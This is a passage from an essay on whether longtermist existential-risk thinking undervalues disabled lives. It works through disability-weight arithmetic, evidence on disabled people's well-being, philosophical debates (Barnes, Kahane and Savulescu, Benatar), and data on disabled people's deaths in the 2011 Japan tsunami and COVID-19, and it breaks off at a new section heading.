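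Someone can discount disabled lives without using an official number, though. In *Practical Ethics*, Peter Singer, who inspired many longtermists, defended the euthanasia of some disabled infants based on their prospects of a worthwhile life. Boston Review recounts how the disability activist and lawyer Harriet McBryde Johnson repeatedly asked him in their 2002 debates why some disabilities should allow anyone to dismiss a life before the person has lived it. Singer's view is better evidence for the charge than anything in Bostrom's calculation. But a longtermist can admire Singer on poverty and reject his view of infants, and that view isn't part of the calculation. It is still worth checking how including it would affect the result.

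### What happens if we drop the discount

Suppose that N people will live in the future if humanity survives, that a share d of them will be disabled, and that somebody discounts each disabled life by w. The people who aren't disabled contribute (1 − d)N to the total and the disabled people contribute dN(1 − w). Adding the two gives

N(1 − dw).

The WHO estimates that about 16% of people have a significant disability, so let d be 0.16. We can set w to 0.2, close to the weight for blindness. Then dw is 0.032, and the future is worth 0.968N.

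Suppose the critics persuade everyone to drop the discount. The value of survival then rises from 0.968N to N, or about 3%. On Bostrom's cautious figure of 10¹⁶ lives, this adds the equivalent of 320 trillion lives. So if longtermists have been undervaluing disabled people in this way, correcting the mistake gives them slightly more reason to prevent extinction.

The table tries some other numbers.

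| Share disabled (d) | Discount (w) | Value of survival | Rise if the discount goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.968N | 3.3% |
| 0.16 | 0.6 (the old weight for blindness) | 0.904N | 10.6% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.9N | 11.1% |
| 1 | 0.187 (everyone is blind) | 0.813N | 23.0% |
| 0.16 | 1 (no better than death) | 0.84N | 19.0% |

The last row represents a common prejudice. In a story from Joel Michael Reynolds, retold in Boston Review, an uncle who refuses to wear a motorcycle helmet says he'd rather be dead than disabled, apparently forgetting that several of the relatives listening to him are disabled. Taken literally, his remark implies a w of 1 or more, at least five times the official weight for blindness. Even with w at 1, he should value survival 84% as much as his disabled relatives do.

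The sum assumes that lives can be added together, as Bostrom's does, and that every life without a disability has the same positive value. It also treats a score for lost health as a score for the value of a life, which the people who produce the weights do not claim it is. It uses one average weight for conditions as different as mild hearing loss (0.010) and an untreated spinal injury at the neck (0.732), and it keeps both d and w fixed for as long as humanity lasts. Counting years of life would be more accurate than counting whole lives, because 16% is the share of people who are disabled at any one time, and many people become disabled late in life.

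None of these assumptions is likely to reverse the result. With d at 0.16, the total falls to zero only if w is 6.25, which would mean that each disabled life is bad enough to cancel out more than five good ones. Hardly anyone believes this about disabled people in general. Someone who rejects adding up lives altogether will reject the sum with or without the discount.

The discount matters much more when we compare two futures in which humanity survives. Suppose a government could ensure, by cures or by controlling who is born, that nobody would ever be disabled again. If the future was otherwise certain to happen, this plan would add 0.032N to its value with the discount and nothing without it. Bostrom's imagined project, which lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe by one in a hundred million, would add only 10⁻⁸ × 0.968N with the discount. So a longtermist who accepted the discount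 would have to rate the government's plan about three million times better than Bostrom's project.

This is where critics should aim the charge about valuation. A small w hardly affects whether humanity's survival matters, but over a long enough future it could lead someone to put an enormous value on eliminating disabled people. The arithmetic would also be indifferent to whether the government did it with eye surgery or with compulsory abortions, unless the longtermist had some further moral principle that ruled out the second. (Most of them do.)

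Setting w to zero for every condition would also be a mistake. A woman with chronic back pain wants the pain to stop, and the formula would give no value to stopping it. One solution is to use Reynolds's distinction between disability and pain, and count the pain as a loss but not the disability. That only works if disabled people who aren't in pain live about as well as other people.

### How well do disabled people live?

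In 1999 the sociologist Gary Albrecht and the anthropologist Patrick Devlieger published *The disability paradox*, based on interviews with 153 disabled people. Of those with moderate to serious disabilities, 54.3% said their quality of life was good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger called this a paradox because most outside observers would have expected such people to find their lives undesirable.

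Reynolds and Landre think this framing begs the question. They argue that people who have never been disabled can only speculate about what it is like, so there is nothing paradoxical about disabled people contradicting them. They draw on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who argues that some experiences change a person so much that she can't know beforehand what they will be like. Paul's argument is a good reason not to trust the uncle on the motorcycle. It also limits what a person who has been blind from birth can tell us about sight, so people who have lived both with and without a disability are especially useful witnesses.

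The 54.3% figure is weaker evidence than its prominence suggests. Albrecht and Devlieger interviewed 153 disabled people to understand how people with serious disabilities came to live well, and we can't infer from those interviews how many others would have given the same answers. Nearly half of the group did not call their lives good or excellent. Albrecht and Devlieger traced low quality of life to disabling environments and a lack of resources, as the social model would predict, but also to impairments that were hard to manage.

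Doctors are more pessimistic about life with a disability than the disabled people they treat. In a survey of 714 practising US physicians, published in *Health Affairs* (2021), Lisa Iezzoni and colleagues found that 82.4% believed people with significant disabilities have a worse quality of life than other people, and only 40.7% were very confident that they could give disabled patients equally good care. Kusterbeck (2024), in *Ethicists Are Addressing Ableism in Medical Education, Clinical Practice*, reports that the survey led the bioethicist Liz Bowen and her colleagues to draw up recommendations for teaching medical students about disability.

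A doctor who says that disabled people's lives are worse on average isn't necessarily prejudiced. If most of her disabled patients are poor and can't get to work on the local buses, their lives may well be worse on average, and she may attribute this to the bus service. The belief becomes dangerous when she applies it to an individual patient. Bowen describes newly disabled patients who refuse treatment because they think life with a disability isn't worth living. Their doctors may feel obliged to respect this as an autonomous choice, but they could first tell the patients what support exists and introduce them to people who have lived well after becoming disabled.

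Some of the best evidence that outsiders misjudge patients' happiness comes from people with kidney disease. Jason Riis and colleagues (2005) gave 49 people on dialysis and 49 healthy people handheld computers that prompted them to record their moods throughout the day for a week. They found no evidence that the patients were less happy, though healthy people expected them to be much less happy. Recording moods as they happen avoids a common objection to surveys, that a patient who calls her life "good" may have lowered her standards for the word. The current disability weight for dialysis is 0.571, and if that number measured the quality of people's days, the patients' moods should have been far worse.

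A study like this can't rule out that the patients had been happier before their kidneys failed. To check that, researchers need panel studies, in which they survey the same people year after year, including some both before and after they become disabled. These studies have produced conflicting results.

*Does happiness adapt?* (2008), by Andrew Oswald and Nattavudh Powdthavee, used a large British panel to estimate that people recover about half of their initial fall in life satisfaction if their disability is moderate, and about 30% if it is severe. Richard Lucas (2007) followed about 680 Germans and 270 Britons who became disabled, using a German panel and the same British one. Their life satisfaction fell by between 0.4 and 1.27 standard deviations, and he found little adaptation over the following years.

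The two papers define disability differently and follow different groups, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Neither supports the popular idea that people always return to their old level of happiness. But a lasting fall in satisfaction doesn't show that the disability itself caused it, because people who become disabled often lose their jobs and some of their friends too. Dylan Smith and colleagues (2005) followed 478 older Americans who became disabled, and found that well-being fell much less among those with above-average wealth. Although money can't repair a spinal cord, it can pay for a lift, a car and someone to help in the mornings.

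None of these results can be converted directly into a value for w. Nobody knows which point on a satisfaction scale is equivalent to being dead, so a fall of one standard deviation in life satisfaction doesn't mean that a life has lost a particular share of its value. The studies do support the claims that w is far below 1 for most disabilities and that some of whatever loss remains is due to poverty and bad design. They don't show whether disability would make any difference in a fair society.

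### Barnes, Kahane and Savulescu

In *The Minority Body* (2016), the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes defends the mere-difference view of physical disability, which holds that being disabled doesn't by itself make a person worse off. She leaves intellectual and psychological disabilities aside, so her argument doesn't cover the people whom critics of existential-risk research are often most concerned about. She compares being disabled with being gay. A gay man may have a harder life because of prejudice, and being gay may close off some experiences to him, but neither shows that it is worse to be gay.

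Barnes can accept that disability sometimes brings real losses. A blind woman, for example, may be sad that she has never seen her children's faces. But Barnes denies that losses like this make blind people worse off overall just because they are blind. Someone who would never want children, or who takes more pleasure in voices, might not lose much. Barnes also allows that a particular disability can be bad for a particular person, and that some of its bad effects would remain in a society without ableism.

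She relies heavily on what disabled people say about their own lives, and argues that we need an independent reason to dismiss it. Philosophers often say that disabled people have "adaptive preferences", meaning that they have learned to want only what they can get. But people without disabilities have adapted to their lives too, and we don't usually discount their testimony. If the only evidence that a man's preferences are distorted is that he is content to be deaf, the argument is circular.

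Critics of the mere-difference view reply that it would permit people to cause disabilities. If being blind is no worse than being sighted, they ask, what does a chemist do wrong by releasing a gas that painlessly blinds everyone in a sleeping village?

Barnes gave two main answers in "Valuing Disability, Causing Disability" (*Ethics*, 2014). First, changing from one condition to another is hard on people even when both are equally good. The villagers have built their lives around sight, and they will have to learn again how to read, cook and cross the road. Second, the chemist had no right to interfere. It would also be wrong to move a sleeping family from Leeds to Lisbon, even if life in Lisbon is no worse.

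Guy Kahane and Julian Savulescu pressed the objection further in *Disability and Mere Difference* (2016). The difficulty is clearest with newborn babies. A baby has no career to lose and no habits to relearn, so the transition to blindness would do it very little harm. Yet most people think it would be terrible for a nurse to blind a baby with eye drops, and good for a nurse to cure a blind baby with them. Both nurses interfere to the same extent, so interference alone can't explain why most people condemn only the first.

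Barnes can say that people react this way because they already think blindness is bad, so the critics can't use the reaction to show that it is. She is right that the intuition might be a prejudice. But the intuition is very firm, and I suspect many blind parents share it, so Kahane and Savulescu's example counts somewhat against her view.

The example can be read without assuming that blind lives go worse. Sight gives a child options, such as driving or painting, and taking them away can wrong her even if she would have lived just as well without them. A father who made sure his daughter could never learn mathematics would wrong her, though plenty of people live happily without it. This also explains why curing the baby is different, since she will still be able to learn Braille. Kahane and Savulescu might reply that options matter because they tend to make lives better, which would narrow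 the difference between the two views but not remove it.

Their position is also more flexible than the medical model. Their welfarist account defines a disability as a stable trait that tends to lower a person's well-being in her circumstances, leaving aside the effects of prejudice. Deafness could therefore be a disability in one place and not in another. They disagree with Barnes mostly about how often such traits would still do harm without prejudice.

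### If most people went blind

Suppose a virus permanently blinds 80% of the world's population in a week and harms them in no other way. Could someone who accepts the mere-difference view dread this?

She could dread it as much as anyone. Of the eight billion people alive, 6.4 billion would lose their sight. About 43 million people are blind now, so roughly 150 people would be newly blind for each person who already knew how to live without sight. Surgeons would have to stop operating and lorry drivers would have to stop driving. Millions might starve before anyone reorganised the food supply, or die in fires, and Barnes's costs of transition would arrive everywhere at once. We can think this terrible without believing that a blind person's life is worse than a sighted person's. It would also be terrible if 80% of people woke up speaking a language that nobody else understood.

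Barnes's view of the same world 200 years later would be more revealing. Suppose everyone is now born blind, because the virus altered the genes its victims passed on and the sighted minority eventually caught it too. People have rebuilt their cities for touch and sound, and they say they are as content as people are today. Barnes should say that they live as well as we do. Kahane and Savulescu could say that they are missing something valuable and would be right to look for a cure.

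Both sides could regret that nobody would ever see a painting again. That would be a loss to human culture even if it left no individual worse off. They could also worry about whether a blind civilisation could protect itself, for example from an asteroid. But blind astronomers could receive the same data as sound, just as sighted astronomers use instruments to turn radio waves, which they can't see, into something they can perceive.

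If we treat the weight of 0.187 as a measure of value, which goes further than the statisticians intend, a permanently blind humanity would keep 81.3% of the value of a sighted one, while extinction would leave none. A researcher who found these two futures about equally bad would have no support from the official weights or from what blind people report about their lives, and the charge of ableism would be fair. It would be unfair to a researcher who feared the week of the virus but was relieved that a blind civilisation would follow.

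Anyone who counts permanent blindness as an existential catastrophe under the broad definition would have to explain why a loss of less than a fifth, on the least favourable reading of the weight, is drastic enough to qualify. If they argued that the survivors could never settle other planets, they would need to defend that claim about what blind engineers can do.

### If no life is good enough to start

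Everything so far assumes that ordinary lives are worth having, which the South African philosopher David Benatar denies. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006), he argues that coming into existence is always a serious harm and that it would be better if humanity died out.

Benatar's best-known argument compares existing with never existing. If a person exists, her pains are bad and her pleasures are good. If she never exists, Benatar thinks the absence of her pains is good, even though nobody is there to enjoy it, but the absence of her pleasures is not bad, because nobody is there to miss them. He concludes that existing has a disadvantage compared with never existing, and no real advantage, even for someone whose only misfortune is a single pinprick.

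Benatar also argues that our lives are much worse than we think. People spend a surprising amount of each day hungry, tired, uncomfortable or frustrated, and almost everyone eventually faces illness and bereavement. He thinks we overlook this because we remember good things more easily than bad ones, get used to our circumstances, and judge our lives by comparing them with other people's.

He separates lives that are not worth starting from lives that are not worth continuing. People who already exist have an interest in continuing to live, so he doesn't conclude that they should kill themselves or be killed. The distinction matters for disability because someone who calls life with a condition "not worth living" may mean only that parents should avoid starting such a life. A disabled person who hears this may reasonably think the speaker is talking about her own life.

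Benatar uses the arguments of disability-rights advocates to support a conclusion few of them would welcome, that no life is worth starting. They say that people without impairments judge disabled lives from their own point of view and exaggerate how much those lives differ from their own. He thinks there is a good deal of truth in this, and he agrees that most people set the threshold for a life worth starting where it suits them, with ordinary lives safely above it and severely impaired lives below. Advocates conclude that disabled lives belong above the threshold with everyone else's.

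In the earlier sum, he makes the value of an ordinary life negative. A larger N then makes the total worse, and dropping the discount for disabled people does not help the case for survival.

But the disability-rights argument about testimony counts against Benatar's claim that our lives are bad. Many doctors think their disabled patients' lives are worse than the patients say, and they can explain the difference by adaptation or low expectations. Benatar says the same about all of us. If a doctor's low opinion of a patient's life doesn't outweigh the patient's own report, it isn't clear why Benatar's low opinion of human life should outweigh what nearly everyone says about their own. John Stuart Mill discounted people's own reports in a similar way when he said that a satisfied fool knows only his own side of the question, but as Boston Review notes, he didn't require clever people to know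 the fool's side.

Benatar can point out that people tend to be optimistic about themselves, as psychologists do find. That is a reason to lower our estimate of how good life is, but not to lower it below zero unless he can show that the bias is large enough. The studies of disability suggest that outsiders who correct for other people's supposed optimism often correct too far, as they did with the dialysis patients.

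Disability-rights arguments don't address his comparison between existing and never existing. That comparison would apply even to someone who accurately described her life as wonderful, so her testimony can't refute it. Critics usually reply by denying one of his four judgements, for example by saying that if the absence of future suffering is good, then the absence of future joy is bad. People can accept or reject that reply whatever they think about disability.

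Benatar's view also shows that the critics can't rely on equality alone. Many of them object to parents who avoid having disabled children because this seems to imply that disabled people shouldn't exist. Benatar says that nobody should have come into existence, so he doesn't single out disabled people. Someone who objected only to unequal treatment would have no objection if everyone stopped having children. To object to that, critics have to say that disabled people's lives are good, not just as good as other people's. Many disabled people do say this, and it gives them a reason to want humanity to survive.

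They would also have a practical reason to fear the ending Benatar prefers, in which humanity dies out gradually by having fewer and fewer children. As the last generation grew old, more and more people would need help, and there would be nobody younger to provide it. Benatar admits that the final people would suffer, but he thinks this is justified because it would spare everyone who would otherwise have come after them.

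## Does leaving disabled people out of planning and research raise the risk?

The last people in Benatar's scenario would need help and have nobody to provide it. Disaster planners often see disabled people similarly, as people who will need help, and seldom ask what help they could give. In their chapter "We Have to Include Everyone", Wells-Jensen and Beard, who are both visually impaired, argue that this habit makes everyone less safe. They criticize the field but share its aim of preventing extinction.

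### The blind character is always rescued

Wells-Jensen, who is blind, once visited a high school theatre class. The teacher gave teams of students three minutes to prepare an improvised scene in which they and a blind companion are in a living room when a fire breaks out. Some teams put the fire out, some roasted marshmallows over it, and occasionally one let the house burn down, but in every scene somebody rescued the blind character. The blind characters joined in the jokes but never helped to solve the problem, even though Wells-Jensen had just talked to the class about inclusion. Beard had very similar experiences at a school in another country.

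Wells-Jensen and Beard point out that in a real fire, the blind woman could be the one who rescues the others. If the lights fail and the room fills with smoke, sighted people can't see where they are going, and a blind woman who crosses the room every day is the obvious person to lead them out. This is plausible in a house she knows, but she might have less of an advantage in an unfamiliar hotel, and smoke would choke her like anyone else. A fire service could test the idea by timing blind and sighted volunteers as they guide people through a training building filled with harmless smoke. A few drama classes are not good evidence of how professional planners think, but it is striking that no team considered that the blind woman might lead the escape.

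The same pattern appears in John Wyndham's novel *The Day of the Triffids* (1951). Strange lights in the sky blind most of humanity, and walking, venomous plants begin to kill people. The plants had been around for years, but the sudden blindness makes them a catastrophe. The newly blind turn to violence and suicide while a few sighted survivors fight on. Some survivors want to concentrate on the plants and others want to look after the blind, but Wyndham portrays the second group as little better than slave masters. He mentions people who were already blind only in passing, as more valuable than the newly blind for domestic service and breeding.

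Sudden mass blindness would be terrible, as in the earlier example of the virus that blinds 80% of the world, and Wyndham is right to describe panic and hunger. But he mistakenly leaves out the people who could help. In a newly blind London, a woman who had spent thirty years teaching blind people to cook and get around would be one of the most useful people there.

Wells-Jensen and Beard recommend three novels from 2015 that imagine such people differently. In Alexis Wright's *The Swan Book*, a mute woman leads Australians and refugees through a world ruined by climate change. The heroine of Nnedi Okorafor's *Binti* uses her unusual mind to make peace between humans and aliens. N. K. Jemisin's *The Fifth Season* is about a hated minority who can control the movement of the earth, though they can't always control the ability itself.

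These books show that stories about catastrophe don't have to treat disabled people as a burden. They give weaker support to the claim that disabled people would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, because the characters' gifts are often extraordinary or supernatural, such as the power to stop earthquakes. Wells-Jensen and Beard themselves make a similar objection when people cite Beethoven, Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking as proof that disability is no barrier, since most disabled people are not geniuses.

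In the film *Bird Box* (2018), creatures drive almost anyone who sees them to violence and suicide. Sighted people survive by wearing blindfolds, and the heroine finally reaches safety in a former school for the blind. An essay in Synapsis, a health humanities journal, takes the film as an argument against eugenics, since a species with more kinds of bodies is more likely to have some that suit a sudden change. The essay also reports criticisms of the film, including the critic Rebecca Willoughby's objection that it makes people with mental illness into agents of evil, because most of them can look at the creatures unharmed and force others to look.

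Wyndham chose a hazard that makes blind people helpless, while *Bird Box* has one that makes them safe. A writer can invent a hazard that helps or harms people with any trait, so neither story is evidence of how disabled people fare in real disasters.

### Who died in the tsunami

The earthquake off north-east Japan on 11 March 2011 caused a tsunami that killed nearly 20,000 people. Six months later the broadcaster NHK published a comparison of death rates, described in Fujii's *The Great East Japan Earthquake and Disabled Persons*. NHK contacted 30 municipalities where more than ten people had died, and 27 answered. In those places 1.03% of the whole population had died, compared with 2.06% of people registered as disabled. Miyagi Prefecture's figures for its coast were 0.8% and 3.5%. People with hearing disabilities had the highest death rate of any group, although Fujii does not say whether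 this was because they missed the warnings.

The gap varied from place to place. The prefectural counts in DINF's *Number of Deaths and Mortality Rate of Officially Registered Persons with Disabilities* show that 15.6% of registered disabled people died in the town of Onagawa, compared with 5.7% of all residents. But in Fukushima Prefecture, the death rate was slightly lower for disabled people (0.4%) than for the whole population (0.5%). The Japanese Cabinet Office's *Mortality rate of persons with disabilities in the Great East Japan Earthquake* gives one reason for the very high rate in Minamisanriku, where 13% of disabled residents died. In that town, 74 people died at the public hospital and 40 at a home for elderly people, and the sites officials had chosen for these buildings mattered as much as the residents' own abilities.

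Age makes these comparisons hard to interpret. *Mortality in the 2011 Tsunami in Japan* (Nakahara and Ichikawa, 2013) used police records to show that death rates tended to rise with age in every region studied. Disabled people are older than average, so they would have had a higher death rate even if disability had made no difference.

One group of researchers could address this problem because they had surveyed older residents of the city of Iwanuma seven months before the tsunami. Aida, Hikichi and colleagues (2017), in *Risk of mortality during and after the 2011 Great East Japan Earthquake*, followed 860 people aged 65 or over who lived in the coastal district that flooded. Thirty-three of them died on the day of the tsunami, including 28 of the 710 who had been independent in daily life (3.9%) and one of the 46 who had been disabled (2.2%). After adjusting for age, distance from the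 sea and other differences, the researchers estimated that disabled people's odds of dying were about a third of those of independent people.

Because only one person in the disabled group died, disabled people's odds of dying could have been anywhere from a twenty-fifth of other people's to more than twice as high. The study shows that the doubled death rate in the NHK survey may not hold when we compare people of similar age, but it doesn't show that disability protected anyone. Across Iwanuma as a whole, the cruder count in DINF's table still shows a higher death rate among disabled people, at 0.7% against 0.4%.

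Osaka, in *Comprehensive Community Care and Disasters*, suggests an explanation for the surprising result. People in Iwanuma who needed nursing care were known to their neighbours and carers, who had made arrangements in advance, and staff evacuated a residence for elderly people. Severely depressed people, whom others often hadn't noticed, had nearly four times the odds of dying. People who often saw their friends also seemed to be at greater risk, perhaps because they went back to help, although that estimate could easily be due to chance. If Osaka is right, planning ahead for disabled people may also save some of their neighbours, because fewer of them would have to go back towards the sea to help.

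The disabled residents of Iwanuma were much less safe after the tsunami. About half of those who survived the day died within the next 38 months, compared with 7% of independent people, and their risk was still about three times as high after the same adjustments. Some of these deaths would be expected among frail people over any three years, but there is similar evidence from elsewhere in Japan. The Japan Times (2024) reported that disabled people made up 21% of those who later died from the physical and mental strain of the 2011 disaster, and 28% after the Kumamoto earthquakes of 2016. Disabled people were an estimated 9% of the population. Age explains part of that gap too.

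### What the pandemic and the UN surveys add

COVID-19 provides evidence from a much larger disaster. Britain's Office for National Statistics linked death certificates in England to the 2011 census, in which people had said whether a health problem or disability limited their daily activities. Between January and November 2020, disabled people made up about 17% of the adults in the study and nearly 60% of those who died with COVID-19. Much of the difference was due to age, but among people of the same age, women whose activities were limited a lot died with COVID-19 at 3.5 times the rate of non-disabled women, and men at 3.1 times the rate of non-disabled men.

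The statisticians then adjusted for where people lived, their income and occupation, and their other illnesses, and the figures fell to about 1.4 for women and 1.1 for men. Disability still mattered, since many people lived in care homes because they were disabled and caught the virus because they lived there. Governments can't change people's ages, but they can reduce the risk in care homes by sending tests and masks in the first month of a pandemic.

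Disabled people rarely get a say in such decisions. The United Nations' disaster office, then called UNISDR, first asked them about it in 2013. Its *Living with disabilities and disasters* (2014) reports that 85.6% of 5,717 respondents had taken no part in disaster planning in their communities. Ten years later, the *2023 Global Survey on Persons with Disabilities and Disasters* (2023), from the same office, now called UNDRR, found that 86% of 6,342 respondents from 132 countries had taken no part. In the second survey, 57% said they would be willing to take part, and only 8% said their local plan addressed disabled people's specific needs. The share without a personal disaster plan rose from 72% to 84% between the two surveys.

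These are not random samples. The Partnership for Inclusive Disaster Strategies' *Global Survey for Persons with Disability in Disaster-Prone Areas* (2023) was one of the open calls for the second survey, which disabled people and carers could fill in online. Such a survey misses people without internet access and probably attracts people who care about the subject, so the rise from 72% to 84% could reflect a change in who answered. But people who volunteer for a survey about disaster planning are probably more likely than others to have taken part in it, so the true participation rate may be lower than 14%.

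Fujii describes what can go wrong in a plan made without disabled people. In 2005, Japan told its local governments to keep lists of residents who would need help in an emergency. But few disabled people had registered, and the helpers were often elderly themselves. After the tsunami, most officials refused on privacy grounds to give aid groups their records of disabled residents. By October 2012, only two of the 128 municipalities in the three prefectures had released them.

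This evidence strongly supports the claim that poor planning kills disabled people. There is less evidence on Wells-Jensen and Beard's more original claim, that disabled people would help save everyone else, because hardly anyone has counted the people disabled rescuers have saved.

### How many survivors would be injured?

Wells-Jensen and Beard also argue that a global catastrophe would disable a great many people. They start from a rule of thumb that natural disasters injure about three people for each person they kill, and an assumption that wars injure about nine. They write that a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity might injure between a third and all of the survivors.

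The arithmetic is right. Out of eight billion people, 800 million would die and 7.2 billion would survive. Three injuries for each death makes 2.4 billion, a third of the survivors, and nine makes 7.2 billion, which is all of them. In general, if a share f of the population dies and there are r injured survivors for every death, the injured share of the survivors is

rf / (1 − f).

At nine injuries per death, everyone is either dead or injured once a tenth of the population has died, so the ratio cannot hold in any catastrophe that kills more than 10%. The ratio of three to one cannot hold above 25%. Ratios from ordinary disasters therefore don't apply to catastrophes large enough to threaten civilisation.

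The ratio of injuries to deaths also varies a great deal among ordinary disasters, as Wells-Jensen and Beard acknowledge. *The human impact of earthquakes from 1980–2009*, a review of several databases, counts 995,219 injuries and 372,634 deaths, or about 2.7 injuries per death, close to the rule of thumb. But for the 2011 earthquake and tsunami, Japan's Cabinet Office recorded only 6,077 people wounded, against 15,858 dead and 3,057 missing. Most of the victims drowned, and people caught by a tsunami tend either to die or to get away. *The ratio of injured to fatalities in earthquakes* (Wyss and Trendafiloski, 2009) estimates injuries from the strength of the shaking and the type of building, instead of using one ratio everywhere.

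The ratio of nine to one is also at the high end for wars. American forces had a little over two wounded for each battle death in the Second World War. They had about nine in Iraq after 2003, but those soldiers had body armour and quick helicopter transport to surgeons, neither of which survivors of a nuclear war would have.

| Ratio | Injured per death | Injured share of survivors if 10% die |
|---|---|---|
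| Rule of thumb for natural disasters | 3 | 33% |
| Assumption for wars | 9 | 100% |
| Earthquakes, 1980–2009 | 2.7 | 30% |
| Japan, 2011 (counting the missing as dead) | 0.3 | 4% |

An injury isn't the same as a disability, either. According to Our World in Data's *People affected by natural disasters*, EM-DAT, a widely used disaster database, counts people as injured if they need immediate medical help for an injury, trauma or illness. That includes someone who breaks a wrist and is back at work in two months. If, for illustration, one in ten of the injured had a lasting impairment, the ratio of three to one would give 240 million newly disabled people, or about 3% of survivors.

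However, the case for an accessible recovery doesn't depend on these numbers. About 1.3 billion people are already disabled. Even if they died at twice the average rate in a catastrophe that killed 10% of humanity, about a billion would survive, outnumbering the newly disabled by four to one. If emergency workshops had steps at the door and instructions for purifying water were given only on the radio, many of them would find it harder to work or stay healthy. Many would also have more practice than their neighbours at getting by without lifts or buses.

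It is less clear how much this would reduce existential risk. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's people, and Europe recovered without giving much thought to accessibility. A catastrophe that killed 10% of people would be existential only if humanity never recovered, which seems unlikely whether or not recovery plans were accessible. Access would matter more after a much worse catastrophe, when a small group of survivors would need everyone's skills.

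### Better forecasts

Wells-Jensen and Beard then discuss three areas of research in which disabled people could help reduce the risk. The first is foresight, the study of what may happen. They describe superforecasters, the people who do best in forecasting tournaments, as open-minded, willing to learn and ready to accept the role of chance. They expect these traits in people who are used to living in a world that wasn't designed for them.

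This is a reasonable guess, but they don't have data to support it. As far as they know, neither the inventors of superforecasting nor its critics have considered whether such traits are more common among disabled people. Their claim that superforecasters' success does not come from superior intellect is too strong. The psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, who helped run the best-known tournament, found that superforecasters were more open-minded than other participants but also scored higher on intelligence tests.

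Their second argument is that foresight needs a diverse group of people, whatever each person in it is like. The best-known mathematical support for such claims is a theorem that the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published in 2004, often summarised as "diversity trumps ability". Hong and Page imagine people looking for the best solution to a problem. Each person improves a proposal by her own method until she gets stuck, and then someone else tries to improve it further.

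Hong and Page assume that everyone agrees on how good each proposal is, that nobody always finds the best one alone, and that whenever a proposal isn't the best, somebody in the population can improve it. Under these assumptions, a group chosen at random from a large enough population does better than a group of its best individual performers. In a very large population, the top performers are all copies of the single best one, so they get stuck on the same proposals, while a large random group will include somebody who can improve them.

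The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in 2014 that the theorem is close to trivial, because its assumptions guarantee that the random group contains the people it needs and that the top group consists of copies of one person. Real experts differ from one another. The first assumption also fails in existential-risk research. If a blind researcher and a sighted one disagree about the chance of a devastating pandemic this century, no one can score their answers in time to learn which was better.

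A simpler result, and a more useful one here, is that when a group averages its members' estimates, the squared error of the average always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their estimates. Suppose a town wants to know what share of its residents won't leave when the sirens sound, and the true answer is 20%. Two officials guess 10% and 12%, so their average is 11% and its squared error is 81. A deaf resident, who knows how many people won't hear a siren, guesses 32%. Her guess is further from the truth than either official's, but it brings the average to 18% and the squared error down to 4.

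Diversity doesn't always help, though. If the third person had been a fan of disaster films who guessed 80%, the average would have been 34% and the squared error 196. Both newcomers add variety, but the deaf resident improves the forecast because she knows something the officials have overlooked and errs in the opposite direction. We should expect a similar benefit when people estimate how a population will respond to a warning or a quarantine, but it is harder to see why being deaf would help someone estimate the number of asteroids.

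The forecasting tournaments are better evidence for teamwork than for diversity. In the first year of Mellers and Tetlock's project, volunteers who forecast in teams were 23% more accurate than those who forecast alone. But the organisers did not compare diverse teams with uniform ones, and most volunteers were well-educated men. A researcher could test the claim about disability directly by asking matched teams with and without disabled members questions about evacuations and epidemics.

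The field may already have more disabled people than its members realise. The only data Wells-Jensen and Beard could find come from a survey of readers of *Slate Star Codex*, Scott Alexander's former blog, which is popular with existential-risk researchers. Unusually many of these readers reported depression, anxiety, autism or ADHD. The survey wasn't limited to researchers, and it covered only mental health and neurodiversity. But if the pattern holds in the field, the disabled people missing from it are mainly those with other disabilities. Beard, who is neurodivergent, finds that being so has helped them to be creative and productive. But burnout is common in the field and, according to the chapter, particularly affects disabled people.

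### Bodies in space

The second area is space settlement, which some longtermists support as insurance against a disaster on Earth. Wells-Jensen and Beard argue that space disables everyone. Even astronauts who have never had trouble walking must learn to move without weight, in cramped rooms and strange light. People who already live in surroundings that don't suit them may adapt faster. Wells-Jensen and Beard add that designs for disabled crew often help everybody. Controls that a blind astronaut can tell apart by touch would also help a sighted one when the lights fail, just as the raised dots on the F and J keys help sighted typists.

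The best evidence for a physical advantage comes from studies that the US Navy and NASA began in the late 1950s with eleven deaf men from Gallaudet College in Washington. Most had lost their hearing to meningitis, which had also damaged the balance organs of their inner ears, and the men did not get motion sick. Four of them spent twelve days in a room that turned ten times a minute. On a rough ferry trip off Nova Scotia, the men played cards while the researchers became too ill to continue.

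These men had an advantage, because about half of all astronauts feel sick in their first days of weightlessness. The advantage came from damage to their sense of balance, which many deaf people don't have. The men made a valuable contribution to space research, but others set the terms. NASA used them to learn how to protect hearing astronauts and never considered sending them into space.

AstroAccess, an American project, has let disabled people do more of the research themselves. In October 2021 it took twelve disabled volunteers, including Wells-Jensen, on an aeroplane flight with repeated short spells of weightlessness. Deaf volunteers tried signing, blind volunteers tested ways to find their bearings by touch and sound, and others tried modified flight suits. Each spell lasted less than half a minute, so such flights can reveal problems with equipment but can't show how well disabled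 people would live in space for months.

A longer test may come soon. In 2022 the European Space Agency (ESA) chose John McFall, a British surgeon and former Paralympic sprinter who lost his right leg at 19, to study whether someone with a physical disability could work on a space station. In 2025 he became the first physically disabled person to pass the medical checks for a long mission, according to dpa-AFX's *British Paralympian Could Become First Astronaut With Disability To Enter Space* (2026). The British government has since agreed to help the American company Vast find sponsors for his flight. Dossett's *This former Paralympic athlete could become the 1st person with a physical disability* (2026) reported in June that he could travel to Vast's private station as soon as 2027. He had not flown by October, when Sznajderman's *Ex-atleta paralímpico pode se tornar o primeiro astronauta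 com deficiência* (2026) also gave 2027 as the expected date.

McFall would study how his body and his prosthesis behave without gravity. Hayley Arceneaux, who has an artificial bone in her leg, spent three days in orbit in 2021, and Michaela Benthaus, an engineer who uses a wheelchair, made a short flight to space in December 2025. Headlines describing McFall as the first disabled person in space are therefore mistaken.

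None of this shows that including disabled people in space would make humanity safer, which depends first on whether settling space would reduce existential risk. Wells-Jensen and Beard cite Torres for the view that colonies could create new dangers. Other disability scholars reject space settlement. *Record Breaking*, a chapter of *Broken Worlds, Disabled Kin*, argues that any refuge in space would be for "a select privileged and powerful few" who had helped to ruin the Earth. Including one disabled astronaut on a mission would not answer that objection. The design lessons would be useful even if nobody left Earth, because the lights can also fail in a sealed shelter here.

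### Bioethics and the number of people at work

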